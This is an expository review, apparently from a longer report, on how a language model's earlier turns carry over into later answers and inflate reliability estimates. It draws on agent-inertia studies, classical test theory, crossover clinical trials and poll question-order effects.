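An agent is a model that acts step by step in an environment and sees the result of each action. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied agents in eight environments, including mazes, a simulated online shop and a crafting game. They found a pattern in the attention weights, which determine how strongly each new token draws on each earlier one. The tenth token of a new response, for instance, gave unusually high weight to tokens near the tenth position of previous responses. They call this diagonal attention because it looks like a diagonal line in a plot of the weights. They measured it in the model's last layer, averaged over all heads, and counted tokens up to five positions from the exact match.

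As conversations got longer, attention to the model's own responses kept growing while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. Qwen3-8B had more diagonal attention than Llama 3.1 8B and also repeated its last action more often. In the crafting game, it did so in 28% of steps, compared with 6% for Llama.

A maze experiment gives better evidence that the history matters. Wan and colleagues started agents from the same square with an invented history of either four efficient moves or a pointless right-left-right-left loop. Agents that kept only the last six rounds of history scored 3.1 after the bad start, even though the four bad moves soon dropped out of their context. By then, the newer rounds probably contained the same loop. When the software let the history grow to twelve rounds and then cut it back to one, in effect a regular partial reset, the score was 32.8. The two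 histories differed in observations as well as moves, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's own actions.

Wan and colleagues then trained models against inertia. In each situation, they generated one action with a long history and another with a short one, and trained the model to prefer the action from the short history, so no one had to judge which action was better. Diagonal attention fell by more than 10%. With the periodic cuts, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 59.2 to 59.8.

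Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish that diagonal attention causes the repetition. The training could have improved the model's choices in some other way and changed its attention as a by-product. Formatting may also partly explain the diagonal, because every response consists of a thought followed by an action, which tends to put similar words in similar places.

Researchers can test the causal role of attention. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with and without a passage arguing for a wrong answer. In the run with the passage, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from the run without it. In each of four models, one or a few heads accounted for most of the passage's effect. The passage was outside text, not the model's own earlier answer, but the same method would work on diagonal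 attention.

### Old reasoning in a new answer

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* deals with problems that a user reveals or corrects over several turns. In one example, the user asks what John's physical therapy cost, then says that he went twice a week for six weeks, for two hours each time. Before the user has given a price, the model invents an insurance policy that covers 80% of the bill. When the user adds that an hour costs $125, the model correctly calculates the total of $3,000, but then subtracts the invented 80% coverage and answers $600.

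To measure this inertia, the researchers had GPT-4o rate from 1 to 5 how closely the reasoning in a model's last response resembled that in the response before it. Resemblance was usually high, but this alone is weak evidence of inertia, because two good answers to the same problem should also resemble each other. GPT-4o also read the failed conversations and attributed 70–90% of the errors to earlier responses. The researchers did not test this attribution by changing the earlier responses to see if the errors went away.

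The models could still solve the problems. Their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when information arrived bit by bit instead of in a single complete prompt, but by less than 7% when they had eight attempts and only one needed to be right. The conversation history seems to make a wrong line of reasoning more likely without ruling out the right one.

The proposed remedy uses the model's fresh answers as a training signal. The researchers selected conversations in which the model did worse than it would have with all the information in one prompt. They then rewarded it for a correct final answer and, in addition, for a response that the original model would have found likely after reading the single prompt:

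reward = correctness + α × (average likelihood of the response given the single prompt)

The average is a geometric mean over the tokens, and α is small enough that correctness dominates. This training raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's score from 77.2% to 90.3% on mathematics problems revealed in stages, and from 37.0% to 55.2% on programming problems, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Its responses still resembled the previous ones when those were good, but less so when they were bad. Part of the gain came from practice on such conversations, since rewarding correctness alone produced about 60% of the average improvement.

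Other researchers have edited the earlier responses directly. Lin, Liu and colleagues (*Same Evidence, Different Answers*, 2026) masked the passages in which Qwen3-8B had committed itself too early. This helped mainly where the model was leaning toward its own early wrong answer. Li, Li and colleagues (*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, 2026) replaced all the earlier responses in 2,973 conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Padding the replacement to the original length made almost no difference, so the benefit did not come from a shorter context.

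The average gain of 0.027 is hard to compare with GPT-4o's 70–90% because it covers all the conversations, including those that had gone well, and because deleting responses also removes useful intermediate results. Li and colleagues found that replacing one response improved the result in 63.7% of 237 conversations that had clearly gone worse than a single prompt. They tried about six replacements per conversation, though, so some of these improvements may be luck.

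### One mechanism or several?

In all three cases, attention heads carry information from the model's earlier output to its later tokens. A model uses anything in its context this way, so the shared mechanism does not make the three cases one phenomenon.

The direction of the effect is the best evidence against a single mechanism. In Qwen3-8B, which often repeats its actions as an agent, a first Yes made a second Yes more likely in only 45% of Armstrong's pairs. Inertia, a general tendency to repeat, should usually produce this positive coupling. The evidence is not decisive, because some questions call for opposite answers, but a general habit of copying would have to be weak to produce such a figure.

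Diagonal attention cannot explain Armstrong's results either, because a one-word answer has no sequence of positions to line up. It could help explain why a model reuses the steps of an old solution, but copying a step is different from standing by a conclusion. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a faulty draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle and looked only at cases where the model correctly declared the draft wrong. The draft usually still shaped the structure of the new attempt. Even after rejecting the draft, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b did much worse than it did without one, while Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered.

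Li and colleagues also examined the internal states of one model, Qwen3-14B, as they edited its history. The edits that changed its behaviour also changed these states, but the changes differed from task to task, which fits several mechanisms better than one. A more direct test would be to remove Armstrong's shared direction from Qwen3-8B while it works through a maze and count how often it repeats a move. Armstrong measured the effect of removing it on single questions, general knowledge and text prediction, but not on tasks that run over many turns.

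### What this adds to a context reset

Behaviour alone often fits several explanations. Kang proved, for example, that a regularity in survey answers that psychologists had derived from quantum probability theory can also arise from a simple rule, in which respondents repeat their previous answer with a fixed probability and otherwise answer afresh. Finding the regularity in a model's answers would therefore not show which process produced them. Intervening inside the model can make some explanations less likely. In Armstrong's ablation, removing one direction weakens the effect across sports, foods, animals and professions, so it is unlikely that each pair of questions has its own association.

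Evaluators can also use internal measurements to choose which pairs of questions to test for order effects. Pairs with similar commitment directions are worth testing, and evaluators can identify them without running the two questions in sequence.

An ablation that removes the coupling leaves the conversation in place and removes only part of its effect, so it does not necessarily restore the answer the model would give after a reset. The coupling compares a history containing Yes with a history containing No, and neither with a clean context. If either answer raised the probability of a second Yes from 50% to 70%, the coupling would be zero even though the in-thread answers differed from the fresh ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, the ablation also changed 40% of the answers to questions that had no history.

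Outside evaluators cannot use these methods on models whose weights are not public, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so they have to rely on resets and masked histories. Findings from open-weight models are a poor substitute, because the pull of an earlier answer can reverse between two versions of the same model or between two system prompts. To learn how earlier answers affect a particular grading system, an evaluator has to test the system's model with the prompt it will use.

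## Why can repeated answers in one conversation look more reliable than they are?

If the teacher asks the model to grade the essay again in the same conversation and gets another B+, the grade can look more reliable than it is, because the model may have repeated the earlier grade in its context. The usual reliability statistics do not distinguish this repetition from a fresh judgment that gives the same grade, because they assume that nothing carries over from one measurement to the next.

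### Test theory and memory

Those statistics come from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for tests that people take. The theory splits each observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average over endless independent repetitions of the test. It need not be correct: if a grader is always ten points too harsh, the true scores are ten points too low. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

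reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers estimate reliability indirectly. In the test-retest method, they give the same test twice and correlate the two sets of scores. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and equally large on both occasions, the result is:

retest correlation = reliability + Cov(E₁, E₂) / Var(X)

When the errors are independent, the last term is zero and the correlation equals the reliability. Memory makes the errors dependent. Someone who ticked "agree" on a whim and remembers doing so a few minutes later may tick it again, which makes the whim look like a stable opinion.

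Psychologists can wait for people's memories of their earlier answers to fade before testing them again. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a personality questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory-2, whose scores correlated at 0.76–0.84 across eight weeks. With a model, a context reset removes the earlier answers at once. Waiting can do harm, because the provider may update the model in the meantime. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* contrasts two earlier grading studies. Flodén (2025) repeated the grading immediately in the same chat, where the first grades could influence the second. Pack and colleagues (2024) waited at least 90 days, long enough for the model to change.

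Time alone may have little effect on models' answers. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), models' answers to single questionnaire items correlated at 0.56 with answers from about eight months earlier. Answers to duplicate items within one run correlated at 0.53, so the eight months added no detectable noise.

### A model that copies or judges anew

A simple model of repeated answering shows how much memory can inflate the retest correlation. Suppose a language model repeats its earlier answer with probability r, the retention rate, and otherwise draws a fresh answer from the same distribution as in a clean context. Let ρ, the fresh reliability, be the correlation between two fresh answers across a set of essays.

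When the model copies, the two answers are identical and their covariance is Var(X). When it judges anew, their covariance is ρ Var(X). Both kinds of second answer have the same average for each essay, so the covariances combine in proportion:

Cov(X₁, X₂) = r Var(X) + (1 − r) ρ Var(X)

Dividing by Var(X) gives the correlation:

retest correlation = r + (1 − r) ρ

With r = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Half of the variance in these grades is noise, yet 0.8 is within the range of 0.70–0.90 that Lin gives for many established tests for people.

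The error matters for any later use of the grades, because a measure's correlation with any other variable cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If the grades had a reliability of 0.8, their correlation with expert grades, for example, could be as high as 0.89. Their actual reliability is 0.5, so the limit is √0.5, or 0.71.

The figure of 0.8 by itself reveals nothing about copying. It could come from a model that never copies and has a fresh reliability of 0.8, or from one that grades at random and then repeats itself 80% of the time. Two fresh answers per essay settle the matter, because they give ρ, and the formula can then be solved for r:

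r = (retest correlation − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Both numbers in the example are realistic. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice, with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases and correlated at 0.55. Huang and Zhang's experiment with unusual moral verdicts gives a rough estimate of r. If the models either copied or judged anew, their switching rate of 33% is (1 − r) times the 79% expected from fresh answers, so r is about 0.58. The same calculation on Huang and Zhang's hardest arithmetic problems gives an r of at least 0.96 for three of the models.

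Real models probably don't have a single retention rate. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B was more likely to abandon an answer when it was less confident. The formula still works if r differs between essays, but r is then an average that gives more weight to essays whose fresh grades vary most. Those essays count more because copying an earlier B+ doesn't make the grades look more reliable if the model would have given a B+ anyway.

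The estimate also includes anything else in the conversation that pushes both answers in the same direction, so attributing it to the model's own answers requires a masked history. Carryover can also lower agreement. Lin notes that in long sessions, recent text can outweigh earlier answers and lead a model to contradict itself.

### The conversation as a source of variance

With more than two answers per essay, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation. They arrange the scores in a table with one row per essay and one column per repeat. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses this version, with k = 5 repeats:

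ICC = (MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (k − 1) MS_E)

MS_R measures the variation between rows, and MS_E measures what is left after removing the row and column averages. Removing the column averages makes this ICC ignore any shift that affects all essays equally. If three essays get 60, 70 and 80 points in one grading and 50, 60 and 70 in the next, this ICC is 1, while a version that measures absolute agreement is 0.67. An evaluator who suspects that a model becomes harsher during a conversation therefore needs the absolute-agreement version.

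Researchers can also compute an ICC for the average of several runs, which is higher than the ICC for a single run. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), some measures were much less reliable on a single run with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the reliability of a four-run average was similar for both models. Someone who runs the model once per case would learn little from the four-run figure.

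Generalizability theory extends this approach to several sources of error at once. Researchers estimate how much variance each source contributes, then use a decision study to calculate how reliable other designs would be. Suppose that 50% of the variance in grades comes from differences between essays, 30% from a tendency to grade a particular essay high or low throughout a conversation, and 20% from differences between repeats within a conversation. Two grades of the same essay then correlate at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 if they come from the same conversation, and at 0.5 if they come from different conversations, as in the copying example.

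With c conversations per essay and m answers in each, the reliability of the average is:

G = σ²(essay) / [σ²(essay) + σ²(conversation)/c + σ²(repeat)/(c × m)]

| Design for each essay | Reliability of the average grade |
|---|---|
| 1 conversation, 1 answer | 0.50 |
| 1 conversation, 20 answers | 0.62 |
| 4 conversations, 1 answer each | 0.80 |
| 20 conversations, 1 answer each | 0.95 |

Four fresh answers are more reliable than twenty answers in one conversation, and asking more questions in that conversation could not raise the reliability above 0.625. If the teacher treated the twenty answers as independent and used the correlation of 0.8, the standard formula for averages would give a reliability of 20 × 0.8 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) = 0.99.

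For fresh answers, the formula gives the number of repeats needed. A reliability of 0.8 requires n = 4 × (error variance) / (variance between essays), which is 4 in this example. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) applies this rule to the brands that models recommend and advises researchers to estimate both variances in a pilot study. The number of runs needed depends heavily on what researchers want to tell apart. Across 250 different questions, five runs gave a reliability of 0.96, and one or two were enough for 0.8. Across five versions of one question about gifts, five runs gave only 0.27, and the confidence interval, from 0 to 0.52, was too wide to determine how many runs were needed.

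Żatuchin, who is affiliated with a company whose product uses the method, originally recommended fixed numbers of runs. The paper's second version withdraws those numbers because they came from synthetic data.

A pilot should also vary factors such as the judge model, not only repeat runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) finds that the choice of judge model usually contributes much more variance than further replications do. The pilot also needs at least two runs of each combination of factors, because a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor" (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026).

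### Personas within and between conversations

Researchers who simulate people with models need each simulated person to stay the same. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, to play adults with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. The models filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Across 3,473 separate conversations, the assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in these self-reports, and 6.8% was unexplained.

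The first figure is high partly because the personas' average scores were so far apart, at 1.2 for the low persona and 29.0 for the high one. The same amount of noise would make up a larger share of the variance if the personas were more similar.

In another 1,370 conversations, the model talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns and filled in the questionnaire after turns 6, 12 and 18. Here the researchers estimated the conversation as a separate source of variance. The conversation accounted for 5.47% of the total variance, the turn for 0% and the unexplained remainder for 2.58%. About two thirds of the variance not due to persona, model or prompt was therefore common to all three questionnaires in a conversation. Averaging three questionnaires from one conversation would leave error variance equal to 6.3% of the total, compared with 2.7% for one questionnaire from each of three conversations.

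The analysis probably overestimates the conversation's share of the variation in scores, because it had no term for combinations of persona and prompt format. The moderate persona scored 12.5 with one format and about 19 with the other two, while the low persona scored close to zero with all three. These differences recur in every conversation with the same combination, but the analysis could only count them as differences between conversations.

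Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues conclude that the self-reports are highly stable within conversations, since the averages hardly moved between turns. But the models could have produced the same result by rereading the persona's instructions or, if the earlier questionnaires stayed in the context, by copying their previous answers. The models' behaviour did change. Three of the seven models also rated the conversations without seeing the persona's instructions, and their average rating of the high persona fell from 17.5 to 14.0 while its self-report rose by 0.2. The researchers note that a change of topic or the way models rate longer texts may have caused the fall.

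*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) also tested accuracy, using personas built from five published cases with known questionnaire scores. Six models played each patient 50 times in separate conversations. For 30% of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 answers were identical. Yet every model overstated the patients' symptoms on average, by 0.7 to 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 6. The mildest patient had scored 2.64, but the models' scores for that patient ranged from 4.08 to 5.37.

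The models rated concern about weight and body shape near the maximum for every patient, regardless of how severe the case was. The four models also tested playing a healthy woman scored close to zero in that role, so they did not exaggerate symptoms in general. Over a conversation of nine exchanges, four of five models moved slightly further from the true scores, by 0.08 to 0.22 points.

### Personality tests with and without history

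Conversation history can also make separate sessions agree with one another. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models from 2022–2024 a 120-item personality test. They asked each item either in isolation or in one session that kept all the earlier items and answers. They consider isolated questions artificial because real conversations have a history. They ran each version three times and counted the items that received the same score in all three runs. In some sets of runs, they also changed the temperature, the instructions, or the wording or order of the material.

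History raised this agreement in 30 of 42 comparisons and lowered it in 8. Some of the changes were large:

| Model | What differed between the runs | Same score in all runs, isolated items | Same score in all runs, one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Wording of the options | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Order of the options | 45.0% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Instructions | 13.3% | 76.7% |
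| GPT-4 Turbo | Instructions | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Temperature | 40.0% | 24.2% |

The model could not copy answers from one session to another, so this is different from asking an item twice in one conversation. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the gain to in-context learning, in which earlier items and answers serve as examples of how to respond. If the first answers are similar in all three sessions, the later answers follow similar examples. The runs also used the same item order, so any effect of order would have been the same each time.

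The conversation history also changed the measured personality, most of all for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The more consistent scores were not much more accurate, at least in the one test where accuracy could be checked. In that test, Sandhan and colleagues had the two GPT models play 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had rated. With history, GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement between runs rose from 34.8% to 51.0%, but its average error fell only from 6.94 to 6.45, compared with 8.21 for random answers.

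Another experiment shows that consistency can come entirely from the conversation history. The models originally chose the neutral option, (c), for only two or three of the 120 items. When Sandhan and colleagues changed all the earlier answers in the session to (c), the two GPT models chose it for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. Repeated sessions of Gemini or Llama with that history would agree almost perfectly on an answer these models rarely give otherwise.

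### Essay graders and the halo effect

Sunkavalli's audit of twelve essay graders, from August 2026, used separate calls throughout its main experiment, so it measures what fresh repeats can and cannot do. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. For the 977 Portuguese essays, the variance in scores came from these sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
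| Essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Severity of the model | 16.7% |
| Model's reaction to a particular essay | 14.3% |
| Repeated calls | 7.8% |
| Topic | 3.5% |
| Model's reaction to a particular topic | 1.0% |

Repeated calls can reduce only the 7.8%. A decision study that generalizes from one model to the whole group of graders must also count the differences between models as error. For essays on the same topic, one call to one model then has a reliability of 0.59, and unlimited calls to that model would raise it only to 0.64. One call to each of three models gives 0.81.

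Agreement among models does not establish accuracy. Sunkavalli tested models' accuracy on English essays that two trained people had scored, and predicted that the models' scores would be at least as close to one rater's as the other rater's were. The best model met this standard on one of four sets of essays. On another set, scored on a 12-point scale, its typical error was 3.54 points, compared with 1.88 between the two raters.

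Carryover can also occur within a single answer. The Portuguese essays receive five scores for different skills, and a model that writes all five in one reply has the earlier scores in its context when it writes the later ones. Any rater may let a general impression influence each score, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli measured it as the average correlation between the five scores after accounting for the essay's overall quality, the model's severity and the difficulty of each skill.

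When six inexpensive models scored each skill in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. Sunkavalli added this test after seeing the main results and used only 125 essays, so it needs replication. Separate calls presumably also removed the other four skills from the prompt, so the drop cannot be attributed solely to the absence of earlier scores. Whether models show more halo than trained people is unresolved, because Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested they might, but a later one on matched essays pointed the other way.

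Halo makes a total score look more reliable than it is. Measures of internal consistency treat the five scores as repeated measurements of one quality, so they count an error common to all five as part of the true score. If the unexplained parts of the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.31, they add 1 + 4 × 0.31 = 2.24 times as much variance to the total as they would if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.16, they add 1.64 times as much.

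### When a reliability coefficient misleads

Fresh answers remove carryover, but the coefficient computed from them can still overstate the model's reliability. At temperature 0, a model that only slightly prefers one answer may give it every time. In *CAPE*, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave every isolated item the same score in three identical runs, but only 25% of the items kept their score when the wording of the options changed. Sunkavalli found that the temperature setting caused between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated calls, depending on the model.

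Reliability depends on the whole procedure used to collect the answers. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) compared two sessions in which GPT-4o mini rated how familiar English metaphors were. Ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.99 when collected through the API and at 0.68 when collected through the ChatGPT website.

A coefficient can also be low or high because of the material. Suppose a model passes 95% of essays at random. Two fresh runs would agree on 90.5% of the essays (0.95² + 0.05²), but their correlation would be zero. When the essays differ greatly in quality, the correlation can be high even for a careless grader, who can still tell an excellent essay from an empty page.

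*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) measures how strongly differences in answer quality affect KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency for yes/no scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten facts, and 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for these verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free ones. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. With one judge and one prompt, none of the variance in scores can be attributed to the judge, so Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts a fact (10.4% here) and how often it wrongly rejects one (0.1%).

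In questionnaire studies, reliability also depends on the population measured. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports internal consistencies of 0.93 to 0.97 for its scales. These figures describe how well the scales distinguish the 25 models from one another, so they do not carry over to a study of one model, where there are no differences between models to detect.

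Lin warns against treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 participants. More completions give a more precise estimate of how that model answers that prompt, but not of how other models or people would answer. The completions all have the same true score, so the reliability of the differences between them should be zero. But if each completion contains a whole questionnaire, a chance answer near the start can influence the rest, so some completions will look consistently outgoing and others consistently shy. If ten items have an average correlation of 0.3, the usual reliability coefficient is 10 × 0.3 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.81, which researchers would normally take as good evidence of a stable trait.

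## How can order and carryover effects be measured and controlled?

Researchers measure order effects by presenting the same items in different orders and comparing the results. Medical statisticians have studied carryover since the 1960s, because the first of two drugs may still affect a patient who is taking the second. Their experience suggests that preventing carryover is safer than detecting and correcting for it. Evaluators can prevent it in a language model just by starting a new context for each item, but they often put many items into one prompt to save money.

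### The crossover trial

In the simplest crossover trial, half of the patients take treatment A and then B, and the other half take B and then A. Each patient is compared with themselves, so the large differences between patients drop out. The usual model of a score is:

y = μ + subject + period + treatment + carryover + error

Here μ is the overall average, and the subject effect is how far a patient lies above or below it. The period effect is anything that changes for everyone between the two periods. A textbook chapter, *Crossover trials*, gives weather as an example, since it might make headaches worse in one period. Carryover is zero in the first period, and in the second it is whatever remains of the first treatment.

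Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023), in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease*, simulated such a trial, with settings from a real trial of balance exercises. In the simulation, the treatment raises a balance score by 2 points, and everyone scores 2 points lower in the second period. Patients who get the treatment first keep 1 point of the benefit in the second period. The expected scores are:

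| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Treatment minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment first | 20.5 + 2 = 22.5 | 20.5 − 2 + 1 = 19.5 | 3 |
| Control first | 20.5 | 20.5 − 2 + 2 = 20.5 | 0 |

The average of the two differences is 1.5, although the true benefit is 2. Without carryover, the differences would be 4 and 0, and their average would be correct. The period effect cancels because it raises one difference by 2 points and lowers the other by 2. Researchers use both orders for this reason, a method called counterbalancing. Carryover cancels only if both treatments leave equally much behind:

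expected estimate = true difference − (carryover of A − carryover of B) / 2

In the real trial, the seven patients who exercised first scored 21.4 at the start, 25.0 after the exercises and 24.1 after the usual care that followed. The last score was probably high because their balance was still better from the exercises, not because usual care works almost as well as exercise.

### Washout periods

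The standard precaution is a washout, a break between treatments long enough for the first to wear off. Researchers can calculate the length for a drug from how fast the body eliminates it, but nobody knows how long the effects of exercise or brain stimulation last. During a long break, patients can drop out or their disease can progress, and some treatments, such as vaccines, never wash out.

Researchers often skip the washout or guess how long it should be. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) found a reported washout in only 34 of 83 trials of glaucoma treatments. Sparrow and colleagues reviewed 36 trials in Parkinson's disease. Nine had no washout, and researchers justified its length in only two of the other 27.

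When stopping treatment is unsafe or takes too long, researchers can discard the first measurements of each period instead. Schmid and Yang (2022), in *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, call this an analytic washout. It is common in trials where a single patient alternates between treatments, but it depends on an untestable assumption about how long the carryover lasts.

### Why testing for carryover first made things worse

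Grizzle proposed another remedy in 1965. The statistician first tests for carryover by comparing the two groups' average scores over both periods. Every patient has taken both treatments, so a difference between the groups suggests carryover. If the test doesn't detect carryover, the statistician compares the treatments within patients, as usual. If it does, the statistician compares the groups using only first-period scores, which carryover cannot affect.

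Textbooks taught this two-stage procedure as standard, but Freeman showed in 1989 that it produces too many false positives. Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, illustrates this with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, in which the treatments are equally good and there is no carryover. A test at the 5% level should give about 50 false positives. The comparison within patients gave 50 and the comparison of first periods gave 53, but the two-stage procedure gave 91.

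This happens when, by chance, one group is assigned more patients who would do well on any treatment. That group's average over both periods is then higher, which looks like carryover. The procedure then compares the groups on the first period alone, where the same imbalance looks like a treatment effect. In the 99 trials where the test falsely detected carryover, the first-period comparison found a false treatment effect 48 times. The usual comparison would have avoided this problem because it compares each patient with themselves.

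Senn also objects that failing to find carryover does not show it is absent, since the test compares different patients and so has little power. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, he concludes that an adequate washout is the only defence. But researchers have kept using the procedure, as Senn (2022) complains in *Viewpoint*. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, for example, describes a plan to run two carryover tests on each outcome and to use only the first period if either was significant.

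Unlike Senn, Sparrow and colleagues recommend always including a carryover term in the analysis, whether or not it is significant. In their simulations, this removed the bias, but in the basic setting it tripled the variance of the estimate and lowered the chance of detecting the true effect to 43%, from 61% with the biased analysis. In a reply to a reader, Senn points out that adjusting for carryover amounts to using only the first period, so the loss of precision is to be expected.

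### Where a language model differs from a patient

A context reset completely washes out the conversation. A washout in a clinical trial takes time, and participants may drop out while they wait, but a reset is immediate.

An evaluator can also test a model in both orders from the same starting state, by opening one conversation with item A and another with item B. Patients rarely take both orders, because doing so would double their time in the trial and their condition would have changed by the second round. Since the same model takes both orders, there are no separate groups that might differ by chance, so the imbalance that ruins the two-stage procedure cannot arise. Sampling noise remains, but more runs reduce it.

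Statisticians treat using only the first period of a medical trial as a last resort, because it discards half of the data. With a model, first-period data are answers given in a fresh context, and evaluators can get another with one more request. Using only these answers is therefore the obvious default for evaluators.

In a clinical crossover trial, a period effect can come from changes in the weather or the disease, but between two turns of a conversation the only change is that the text gets longer. If the model grades the second item more harshly regardless of what came first, the earlier text must be responsible in some way, perhaps just through its length. An evaluator can check this by putting an unrelated item of similar length first.

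Evaluators sometimes find no order effects in a small pilot and then grade everything in one conversation. Senn's objection to a negative test still applies, because the pilot may have been too small to detect them.

### Question order in a poll

In a drug trial, carryover is a nuisance, but survey researchers study it for its own sake. On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 people whether they generally thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Al Gore. Half of them heard the question about Clinton first, and the other half the question about Gore, as *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* recounts. The share who said yes was:

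| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points among people who had not yet been asked about the other man, but by only 3 among those who had.

The poll also shows a limit of counterbalancing. Averaged over the two orders, Clinton's rating is 53.5%, which is neither his rating on his own nor his rating after Gore. Counterbalancing makes comparisons between items fairer because each item appears equally often in each position, but it does not recover the answer people would give without the other question.

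### A model of two questions

A simple explanation for the poll is that some people repeat their first answer. The previous section used such a model for a question asked twice, and Kang applies it to two different questions. With probability r, the respondent repeats the first answer, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of a yes to each question when it comes first, then:

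P(yes to B, asked second) = r p_A + (1 − r) p_B

r must be 0.39 for Clinton's rating to rise from 50% to 57%, and 0.44 for Gore's to fall from 68% to 60%. A retention rate of about 0.4 therefore explains both changes fairly well.

The model also predicts how often the two answers disagree. The respondent must answer afresh and come to a different answer:

P(answers disagree) = (1 − r) [p_A (1 − p_B) + (1 − p_A) p_B]

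Exchanging A and B leaves this formula unchanged, so disagreement should be equally common in both orders. In the poll, the rates were nearly the same, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. This is the regularity from quantum probability theory mentioned earlier, which psychologists call the QQ (quantum question) equality. It held closely across 72 datasets.

However, the poll does not confirm the repetition model. With r = 0.4, the answers should disagree in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases, not 22%. The model treats fresh answers as unrelated, but people who trusted one of the two Democrats probably tended to trust the other as well. More broadly, the model predicts larger order effects when the two first-position ratings are further apart, but Kang reports a correlation of only 0.04 in the human data. A mixture of different kinds of respondents can also satisfy the equality if the mixture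 is the same in both orders.

A violation could be more revealing. If respondents repeat a yes more readily than a no, the difference in disagreement between the two orders is:

q = (r_no − r_yes) (p_A − p_B)

Finding this pattern across many pairs of questions would be some evidence that a model holds on to its yes answers in particular. If retention depended on the order of the questions instead, q would follow a different formula.

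### A test without enough variation

Kang tried the test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from old surveys. Like Armstrong, Kang wrote each possible first answer into a separate copy of the conversation and recorded the model's probabilities for the answers to the second question. Multiplying these by the probability of the first answer gives the probability of each pair of answers. Kang then repeated the procedure from a clean context with the questions in the opposite order.

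The technical checks all passed, and q was too large to count as zero for 13 of the 18 pairs. But 17 of the 18 pairs were nearly deterministic, meaning the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. Asking the model to play a survey respondent did not help much, as seven of eight pairs were still nearly deterministic.

Such answers carry little information about r. If a model always says yes to whichever question comes first, its answers will be the same whether it always copies its earlier answer or never does. For one pair, the model said yes to both questions 39% of the time in one order and no to both 100% of the time in the other. The two answers always matched in both orders, so the pair satisfied the QQ equality exactly despite a large order effect.

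The answer labels also affected the results. For 13 of the pairs, Kang had the model answer A or B and counterbalanced the labels by running everything twice, with the labels swapped the second time. In one pair, q was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 describes neither. Swapping the labels changed the verdict on the equality for four pairs, which a single labelling would not have revealed.

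The pilot covers one small model and one way of forcing a choice, so other models may give more varied answers. Kang recommends checking for variation before interpreting any such result.

### More survey items in one prompt

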